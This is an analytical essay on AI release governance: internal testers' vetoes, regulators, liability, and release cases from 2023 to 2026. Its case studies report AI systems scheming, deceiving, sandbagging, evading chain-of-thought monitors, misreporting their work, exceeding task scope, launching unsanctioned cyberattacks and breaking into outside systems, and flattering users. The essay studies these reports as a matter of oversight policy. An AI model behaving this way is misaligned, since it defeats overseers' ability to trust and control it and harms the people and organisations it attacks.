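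A head of safety who runs the tests and also decides on release holds two roles, but both are on the safety side. She would be like an NSA director who could forbid Cyber Command's attacks but wasn't responsible for winning the war. If a bonus tied to launches made her too lenient, there would be no separate tester to object.

When the NSA's staff switch roles, they move from one legal authority to another, and the law limits what they may do under each. The head of safety would have no comparable rules to establish whether she is rating the ransomware finding as a tester or as someone who has promised a launch on Thursday. A company that wanted to combine the roles could at least require her to file the severity rating before she sees the business case, and keep the original if she later changes it. This record would show when she changed her mind, but it wouldn't show her reasons.

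The argument from speed is weak for a launch, which a company usually plans weeks ahead, but much stronger once the model is in use. Suppose a new version of the backup-software trick spreads online on a Saturday night. A head of safety who has both the red team's results and the authority to switch off Heron's coding functions could act within the hour, without waiting for two departments to agree. If she were wrong, customers would lose those functions for a day or two, and the chief executive could decide on Monday whether to restore them.

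## The view that the company should not have the last word

The red-teamer, the head of safety and the chief executive all work for Heron's maker. A successful launch helps pay all three salaries, and the company can replace any of them. Giving the red team a veto would change who wins an internal argument, but both sides would still work for a company that profits from release. Some people conclude that a body outside the company should decide, or at least be able to stop a release.

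OpenAI had just shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on safety tests when Jackson (2026) wrote *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* for the AI publication Transformer. Jackson agreed with the decision but objected to OpenAI being the one to make it. Any company gains from having the best model on the market, and some of OpenAI's users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Companies that are behind have even more reason to ignore a warning. Unless governments can assess models and decide whether they are safe enough, Jackson wrote, the public must rely on "the good intentions of companies that have every reason to behave recklessly".

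Jackson's example also counts a little against his view, since OpenAI gave up a launch it wanted. But one good decision is weak evidence of how OpenAI will decide next time, or how its rivals will.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose many authors included staff of AI companies, makes a more scholarly case that depends less on anyone's motives. It argues that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that the abilities soon spread to other people's models. It calls self-regulation an important first step but says governments will also have to set standards and make companies comply. One option it discusses is requiring companies to obtain a licence before releasing a model. It also warns that a badly designed regime could stifle innovation or end up serving the industry.

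An outside body would need only the power to stop a release. Heron's maker could still shelve its own model, as OpenAI did, but it could no longer release one if the body objected.

### What public bodies can do now

Few of the existing arrangements come close to this.

| Body or rule | Can it require tests? | Can it require disclosure? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body | No | No | No |
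| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department | No | No | No, though other officials have |
| EU code of practice, with the AI Act behind it | Yes | Yes, mainly to regulators | Not in advance, but the European Commission can have a model withdrawn |
| California's SB 53 | Only those the company has promised | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only those the company has promised | Yes | No |
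| White House Accord, a voluntary agreement | No | No | No |

The British institute has some of the most experienced public testers, but it depends on companies for access to their models. Its work on GPT-6 Astra shows the limits of that position. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated tests that the institute ran before the model's public release. Astra launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), and the institute published its findings 25 days later, on 28 September.

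The report doesn't prove that the release was a mistake, because the institute had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks, and Jackson notes that the model often seemed aware it was in a simulation. But OpenAI didn't need to satisfy the institute on either point before releasing the model. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, similarly went on sale about two weeks before AISI published its results. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which tested whether the models could break into a well-defended simulated company network, appeared on 1 December.

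CAISI also tests models by agreement with the companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those companies in May 2026. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) pointed out that the early June executive order on voluntary early access doesn't let officials block a launch either.

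Within two weeks of that order, the government used export law to block two models anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The rule covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer, including Americans, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported.

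Two weeks later the administration allowed Anthropic a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. The same day, OpenAI said it would offer its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the government had approved, as the administration had requested, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026). OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*. CAISI then ran more tests, and in early July the administration cleared Sol for everyone, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

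So the US government can stop a release when it wants to, even though none of its rules on AI releases gives it that power. It also split the jobs much as the companies do, with CAISI testing the model and other officials making the decision. In August the White House settled on a voluntary testing framework, but it had not published the text by September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and points out that outsiders can't tell which models it covers. If Heron's maker had to go through this process, it might not know what it had to show.

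The EU's AI Act requires companies to test the most powerful general-purpose models, including by attacking them, and to reduce any serious risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign the code set their own criteria for acceptable risk, go ahead with a model only if it meets them, and normally bring in independent outside testers. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, but the office doesn't have to approve the report before the model is released.

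Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach these duties up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself and call on the company to restrict or withdraw it. This is the strongest formal power in the table, but it is of little use once a company has published a model's weights.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires openness. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report with each new model. It must also tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The fine for a violation can reach $1 million. Heron's maker could publish a framework that lets its chief executive overrule everyone, and the company would comply with the law as long as she followed the framework.

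New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from January 2027, and will give companies 72 hours to report an incident. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor negotiated changes that removed this ban, the only clause that would have let a court judge the release decision itself.

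The White House Accord has the weakest written terms of the six. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a self-regulatory framework based on internal controls and independent audits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves".

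In December, the White House published deadlines for the Accord. By the end of that month, each company is to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also choose and pay their auditors, who may want to be hired again. Being a separate company did not stop Morton Thiokol from changing its advice to keep NASA, its customer, happy.

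### A regulator has its own testers and deciders

If a government created an agency that had to approve Heron, the agency's specialists would test the model and its director would sign the approval. Someone would then have to decide whether the director could overrule the specialists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a medicine before a company can sell it, had this dispute in 2016.

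The drug was eteplirsen, made by Sarepta Therapeutics for some patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. It is meant to help the body make dystrophin, a protein that these patients lack. The main trial had only 12 patients. In another group of 12, average dystrophin rose from 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44% after 48 weeks of treatment.

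The FDA's reviewers thought this increase was too small to predict any benefit. A panel of outside advisers agreed, by 7 votes to 6. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve eteplirsen anyway. Ellis Unger, a senior official on the reviewers' side, appealed through the agency's procedure for scientific disputes. Robert Califf, the head of the FDA, deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA approved the drug in September.

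Woodcock had reasons to support approval: the boys had no other treatment of this kind, the drug seemed fairly safe, and the law allowed approval based on a laboratory measure that was "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. But according to the record of the appeal, she also said that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", meaning that it needed money from investors to continue its work. She had no share in the company's profits, yet its finances still entered the discussion. The FDA made approval conditional on a further trial to confirm that the drug worked, with results due by 2021, but Sarepta missed the deadline.

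Moving the decision to an agency therefore doesn't settle how much power testers should have. The FDA's reviewers could recommend and appeal, but they couldn't stop the approval. They did have an advantage over most company red teams, because the FDA published the memos from both sides. Before prescribing the drug, any doctor could read why the agency's own experts had objected.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's inspectors

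A new AI agency would probably have too few specialists and might ask the companies to lend it theirs. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the US, has long done this. It authorises some of Boeing's employees to check on its behalf that parts of a new aircraft meet the rules. These employees know the aircraft far better than a visiting inspector could, but Boeing pays them and decides on their promotions.

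Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a faulty sensor reading repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft, from September 2020, includes results from Boeing's 2016 survey of these authorised employees. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

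The survey measured what people felt, so it doesn't show how many approvals were wrong. But the respondents were standing in for the regulator, and they answered about two years before the first crash. The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, and that some authorised employees knew this and didn't tell the FAA.

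In December 2020 Congress made it illegal to interfere with the authorised employees and gave the FAA a bigger part in choosing them. In February 2024 a panel of experts reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, especially in decisions about pay and furloughs.

If a government authorised Heron's red-teamer to certify the model, she would have legal backing when she refused, but she would still depend for pay rises on the company whose launch she had stopped. This might be worse than no public approval, because customers would see a government certificate and assume that someone from the government had checked the model. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee, at least has another employer to return to.

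### Staff, speed and capture

People who would leave the decision with companies usually argue first that outside review would be too slow. The FDA aims to review an ordinary new drug in about ten months. Major AI releases are about 110 days apart, so the company would have two newer models ready before a review of that length finished. Meanwhile, a rival in a country without such reviews could keep releasing models.

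A review doesn't have to be slow, though. US officials cleared GPT-5.6 Sol less than two weeks after restricting it, although without published criteria. The FDA's rule for starting human trials is a better template for a quick check. A company files its plan and may begin 30 days later unless the agency orders a hold. Under the same rule, an AI regulator could block a release but couldn't delay it simply by failing to respond. That would fit a 110-day cycle fairly well, if the agency had enough skilled people to finish useful tests in a month.

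Hiring those people is probably harder than writing the rule, and public testers can also do harm. On 28 July 2026 the UK institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* says the AI agents in the test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute had given them open internet access and turned off some safety filters, as it often does to find out what a model can do. A second round of testing may catch what the first missed, but it also repeats the most dangerous part of the work.

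Regulators can also come to serve the companies they regulate, which economists call capture. Officials may hope for jobs in the industry, or may hear from companies every week and almost never from potential victims. Governments also have their own reasons to want powerful models, as the NSA's interest in Mythos shows. An administration that approves customers case by case, under unpublished rules, could easily reward its friends. Published criteria and written reasons would help with all of these problems. The FDA's handling of eteplirsen was better in this respect than anything the US now does for AI.

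An agency could just as well be too cautious. People blame officials for a disaster they allowed, but hardly anyone notices the benefits lost when they delay a model. Officials are therefore in nearly the same position as the tester in the earlier calculation, who would accept only a 1% chance of harm.

Approval may also favour large companies. A $5 million review would cost a company with $10 billion in revenue 0.05% of that revenue, but it would cost a company with $50 million 10%. Secret rules make this worse because the companies that help write them know what they contain. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy with the framework agreed in August. SB 53 deals with the cost by limiting its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That limit is sensible for paperwork, but small companies can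 also release dangerous models.

### Paying for harm afterwards

Some of these problems disappear if companies can release models without outside approval and courts make them pay for the harm they cause. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with rules set in advance. Lawsuits work better when companies understand their risks better than officials do, and they save the cost of reviewing products that turn out to be harmless. Advance rules work better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm or might never be sued. AI companies know their models best, which favors lawsuits. But a large enough disaster could bankrupt them, and a hospital may never find out which model was used to write the ransomware that hit it, which favors advance rules.

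In the earlier example, with a benefit of 100 and a possible loss of 1,000, the executive's limit was a 40% chance of harm because she felt only a quarter of the loss. If the courts made the company pay for everything, and she felt every payment, her limit would fall to the right level, 10%. If the company could pay only 400 before going bankrupt, her limit would be 100 ÷ 400, or 25%. If victims could also prove their case only half the time, she would expect the company to pay 200 and her limit would be 50%, so the threat of a lawsuit would restrain her less than her concern for reputation did before.

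California is now testing this approach. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and that the company put growth ahead of safety. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports the reply from OpenAI's spokesperson that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

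The suit concerns experimental models that OpenAI was still testing, so liability can reach internal use, which most rules about release ignore. A lawsuit can also bring out facts that a company has not disclosed. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

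The fines are less impressive. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, a small amount for OpenAI. The state also wants court orders to change how OpenAI works and any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost the company far more. Even if the state won everything it asked for, the ruling would come long after the attack.

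A red team's report can also become evidence in a lawsuit. In an earlier case, Florida accused OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT while suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. If Heron's ransomware shut down a hospital, the hospital's lawyers would ask for the finding that the trick still worked once in fifty tries, along with the chief executive's signature accepting the risk. Knowing this, the chief executive might pay for a better filter before the launch, but she might also ask the red team to put less in writing.

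## Are warnings heeded when testers cannot decide? Release decisions from 2023 to 2026

In a lawsuit, a lawyer can demand a red team's report only if she suspects that it exists. The public's other sources on warnings inside AI companies are leaks, former staff and the companies' own announcements, which together describe about ten cases, starting with GPT-4.

### GPT-4, Bing and Bard

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it invited outsiders to attack the model. One of them, Nathan Labenz, the founder of a video company, described the experience on his podcast in November 2023. He tested GPT-4 for about two months, found the safeguards easy to get around, and took his worries to a member of OpenAI's board, who hadn't yet tried the model. OpenAI then dropped him from the programme, by his account for discussing the model with other people.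 He later concluded that OpenAI had been doing more about safety than it had told its red-teamers.

A red-teamer who knows so little about a company's other safeguards could easily block a release by mistake. But the director Labenz approached had no first-hand experience of the model, and OpenAI dismissed Labenz, who was offering to share his.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve new uses of OpenAI's most capable models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had run the test, using an early version of GPT-4, without the board's approval. Microsoft first disputed this, then confirmed it. Kokotajlo also said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and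 did nothing to stop the wider launch.

That launch came in February 2023. Within days the chatbot had threatened some users and told a New York Times reporter that it loved him, and Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges. In November 2022, at least one user had complained on Microsoft's support forum about similar behaviour.

No tester is known to have objected to the Indian test, but Microsoft ran it without asking the joint board, which had the power to stop a release. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey reports that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missing approval only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three disputed additions to GPT-4, and that one director, Helen Toner, asked for the evidence and found approval for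 only one. A red team with a veto would need a way to know that a release was coming, such as a launch tool that doesn't work without the team's approval.

Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that members of Google's responsible innovation team had judged the company's chatbot, Bard, not ready for release because it could cause harm, and that the head of the team had overruled them. Another employee had written in an internal message, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Google had opened Bard to the public in March and called it an experiment.

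The head of the team said instead that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with extra safeguards and warnings. On either account, the reviewers recommended against a release and their superiors went ahead with it. If the leaders read everything the reviewers had written, they took a risk knowingly, but if the head of the team toned the assessment down, they may not have known how worried the reviewers were.

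### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and on 2 May it published an unusually candid account of how it had decided to release it.

The trouble started in training, when OpenAI added a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to reward answers that agree with them. The updated model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small share of users who got it in a trial seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talked to it said that it felt slightly off.

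The testers were mainly concerned about the model's tone and style and didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could have supported their concern. Heron's red-teamer can point to ransomware in seven out of ten attempts, but these testers had only an impression, and all the measurements supported release. OpenAI considered holding the update back but launched it because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

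OpenAI didn't name the person who made the decision or say whether any of the testers had explicitly asked for a delay. The testers may only have mentioned their unease. But the update was a modest revision of a model that people were already using, so they would have lost almost nothing by waiting another week for more testing, while the launch exposed some 500 million weekly users to a fault that nobody yet understood.

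OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, invented facts and an unsuitable personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches on the basis of people's impressions, even when trials with users went well. Testers therefore no longer need numbers to be taken seriously. But OpenAI didn't give them the power to block a launch, so somebody else still decides whether their unease is serious enough.

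The update is the clearest public case in which giving testers a veto would probably have prevented harm, if they had been willing to use it. They may well not have used it, because a tester who can only say that a model feels off may not want to stop a launch on her own authority.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

A month later Anthropic disclosed a much blunter warning from Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation it had asked to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for deception. Apollo found that the model schemed and deceived so often that it advised against deploying the model "either internally or externally". In some tests the model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading malware. Apollo added that these attempts probably wouldn't have worked in practice.

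Anthropic didn't release that version. It had found for itself that the model was too willing to follow harmful instructions, partly because staff had accidentally left a set of examples out of the training data. After training the model further, Anthropic judged that it had largely fixed the problem, and it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Under the policy at the time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the release decision together.

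Apollo could only give advice, and Anthropic both acted on it and published it. But the advice was easy to accept because Anthropic's own staff had noticed related faults, the version was unfinished, and a repair was available. Anthropic also relied mainly on its own tests to show that the repair had worked. The same advice about the final version, given in the week of the launch, would have been a harder test of Anthropic's willingness to listen.

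Apollo's advice also covered internal use. Anthropic's staff had to run the early version to test it, but it isn't public whether they also used it for ordinary work, before or after Apollo reported.

In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its first open-weight language model in several years. The launch had been due the following week, but Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, gave the most important reason for delaying such a release: "this one can't be deprecated".

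OpenAI used the time to retrain the model as an attacker would, making it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even this version did not reach the High level. OpenAI published the weights in August. Altman announced the delay himself, and it isn't known whether a tester had asked for it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, rather than releasing it generally or withholding it entirely. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a general release might have helped criminals before anyone could repair the flaws.

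Anthropic's rules suggest that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, but no public account appears to identify who first proposed the restriction. The testers presumably supplied the evidence about hacking. They may have wanted this restriction, or wanted Anthropic to keep the model to itself. Since nobody has reported a disagreement, the case can't show what happens to testers who lose an argument.

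Anthropic's decision to limit its model to a few organisations does show that a company will sometimes give up sales because of what its testers find. The sacrifice was smaller than it looks, though, because restricting a model attracts a lot of attention, and Anthropic could still charge for a general release later. OpenAI did something similar five months later. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) noted the similarity and reported that OpenAI would at first limit its model to businesses so that they could address their own vulnerabilities.

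### GPT-6 Astra: a pause and then a release

The record for GPT-6 Astra is the most detailed, and it begins with an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The company then stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately. The two-week pause in training was part of the same response.

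Astra had taken no part in the break-in, but its test results were also worrying. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August, a few days into testing, that it could not rule out the Critical level. It based this on the test results and experts' assessments. The next day it announced its conclusion and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

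So the evaluators' warning reached people who could act on it, and they acted within about a day. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that the new security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down.

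The evaluators were only partly responsible for the pause, however. OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, and almost any management would have wanted to be seen doing something. Without the attack, the evaluators' warning might have been taken less seriously.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) noted on 19 August that OpenAI had not said when its largest training run would resume. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place. Four days later it announced both that Astra had reached Critical and that the safeguards were good enough for release.

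The evidence for the first conclusion was strong. Astra got a perfect score on a test of its ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so its staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched Astra break out of a well-protected browser and take control of the computer running it.

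The evidence for the second conclusion is harder to assess. OpenAI's staff set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing a difficult task. With the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI also wrote that it was "performing a new wave of red-teaming", so it had judged the safeguards sufficient while its red team was still attacking them. A red team would find it hard to change a conclusion its employer had already announced, though the remaining attacks may have been a formality after weeks of testing.

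OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first; a wider group of defenders would get them later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

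Many of OpenAI's safeguards involve reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The launch announcement also acknowledged that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there, and less likely to include anything incriminating. The monitors didn't catch Astra when testers told it to do badly on purpose, and it sometimes got past them when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

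OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that Astra did these things mainly when testers told it to, and that in other tests Astra respected security limits more often than Sol had. That argument is reasonable, but it depends partly on monitoring that the same testers had found to be weaker. OpenAI seems to have weighed one set of findings against the other and accepted a risk. It deserves credit for publishing both sets, which is how the public knows about the trade-off.

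On 9 September, after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. An outside critique, *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, argued that several of OpenAI's claims were unjustified, including the claim that Astra could not hide messages in its reasoning. It also suggested that some of the model's apparently better behaviour was a warning sign.

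OpenAI's announcement of 1 September uses "we" throughout and doesn't identify who made the decision. It isn't known whether anyone in the Safety Advisory Group or on the red team asked for more time.

The same episode produced two decisions that have received less attention. OpenAI now requires its Astra models to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before staff can use them widely as coding agents. Whoever sets the pass mark therefore has some power to block internal release, at least until a superior changes the rule. Another unreleased model played a key part in the Hugging Face attack, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had since deactivated it. OpenAI hadn't named the model publicly, and it is unknown who decided to deactivate it.

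### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns that researchers raised during internal testing, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in The Wall Street Journal on 28 September 2026. The model had been due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. It was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help.

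Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, and wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls scope authorization, which means staying within the task it has permission to do. The model would push ahead without asking, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

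These faults are worse together. A user can correct an agent that oversteps if it reports what it did, and can tolerate a vague report from an agent that always stays within its task. But if an agent deletes the wrong files and leaves that out of its report, the user may not find out until she needs them.

News outlets disagreed about how final the decision was. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) and Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not release the model. Zeff reported that OpenAI planned to work on the safety of later, more capable models instead of repairing this one, which helps explain the difference. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers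 waited several weeks for an improvement and never got 6.1.

This is the best evidence that a company will listen to testers who can't decide whether a model is released. Researchers raised a concern when the launch was at most weeks away, and the company gave up the launch, as it would have had to if they had held a veto.

Several things made it easier to say no, though. The testers could compare the model with its predecessor and show that it had got worse, whereas the GPT-4o testers had only a feeling. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure, and launching a model known to overstep its instructions would have looked terrible. The week before, it had again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorization. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) recounts that an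 OpenAI model had also got into an Australian health database, and that Anthropic's leaders, with Altman's support, had called on AI companies to slow down. OpenAI's president was due at a White House meeting about AI the day after the announcement.

OpenAI also had less to lose by heeding the warning than it would have with a new product. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and according to the outside critique of its system card, 6.1 could be trained largely within a week. In the earlier calculation, an executive who felt a benefit of 100 and a possible loss of 250 would accept up to a 40% chance of harm. If an older model already provides most of the benefit, so that the new one adds only 20, her limit falls to 20 ÷ 250, or 8%, even though she cares no more about strangers than before. A company with no recent model to sell might be less willing to heed the same warning.

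The public doesn't know how large the two regressions were, who recommended dropping the model, whether anyone senior argued for launching it, or whether OpenAI's own staff kept using 6.1. Jain explained the decision to reporters but may not have made it. Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that no outside body had told OpenAI to make it.

### Staff fears about unreleased models

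Two months later, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic openly disagreed with their executives over models far more powerful than any the companies had released, according to an Axios report of 24 November that drew on more than two dozen sources (summarised in Farrell, 2026, *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models*). Staff had found the models difficult or even impossible to control in tests. Some employees wanted to stop training altogether, while others thought the companies could bring the models under control. Many complained that executives were out of touch with safety and put profit first.

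The sources were anonymous, and it isn't clear how many of them test models professionally or whether they had put their fears in a formal report. They disagreed with one another, so the executives couldn't have satisfied all of them. Neither company had announced a plan to release the models, so the more pressing decision may be about internal use.

One researcher told Axios that if companies keep making models smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Such a model might behave well whenever the red team was watching. The team would then honestly report that it had found no problems. Letting the team decide on release wouldn't help, because the team would approve the model too.

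### Which warnings become public

Counting these cases would not reliably show how often companies heed testers' warnings. A company that stops a release can announce it and take the credit, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it has good reason to keep quiet when it overrules its testers, who may have signed agreements that stop them from talking.

Suppose companies receive 20 serious warnings, heed ten and overrule ten. If they announce eight of the ten they heeded, and only two of the others leak, the public sees ten cases and concludes that companies heed 80% of serious warnings, when they actually heed 50%.

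The public can also underestimate how often companies heed warnings. Most successful warnings probably lead to a repair before launch, like the one that cut Heron's ransomware rate, and newspapers don't report them. If the public hears about only one of the ten warnings that companies heeded but five of the ten they overruled, it will conclude that companies listen 17% of the time, when the true figure is still 50%.

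The known cases probably also exaggerate how often testers are right. OpenAI disclosed that some testers had been uneasy about the GPT-4o update because the update went wrong within days. If users had been happy with it, the testers' remarks would have stayed internal, along with any other warnings that proved wrong. People who talk to reporters are also more likely to have lost an argument than won it.

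Companies could fix much of this by publishing with each release the number of serious objections and how many the decider overruled. They wouldn't have to reveal dangerous details.

Even then, a larger gap in the evidence would remain, because no red team made the release decision in any of these cases. There is therefore no record of how such a team would behave. It might have stopped Bard and the GPT-4o update but also held back harmless models. In the table, "under its rules" means that the company's policy gives that person the decision, not that anyone has confirmed who made it.

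| Case | Who raised the concern | Who decided | What followed | What the case can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | An outside red-teamer | OpenAI, person not known | OpenAI dropped him and later released the model | Red-teamers may not know about all the safeguards |
| Bing test in India, 2022 | Users; no tester known | Microsoft | A wider launch in February 2023 | A company can bypass a body that has the power to stop |
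| Google's Bard, 2023 | Internal reviewers | Senior leaders, by Google's account | Release as an "experiment" | Managers sometimes overrule a clear recommendation |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Some expert testers | OpenAI, person not known | Release, then withdrawal within days | An impression loses to good numbers, even when it is right |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Apollo Research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under its rules | More training, then release | Advice can work when a repair is available |
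| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Not known | Altman announced the delay | More tests, then release in August | A company may take more care when it can't undo a release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Not known | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under its rules | Release to selected defenders only | A company can restrict a model instead of stopping it |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's evaluators and experts | Chief executive or delegate, under its rules | A pause, then release with limits | Findings can cause a costly delay, at least after an accident |
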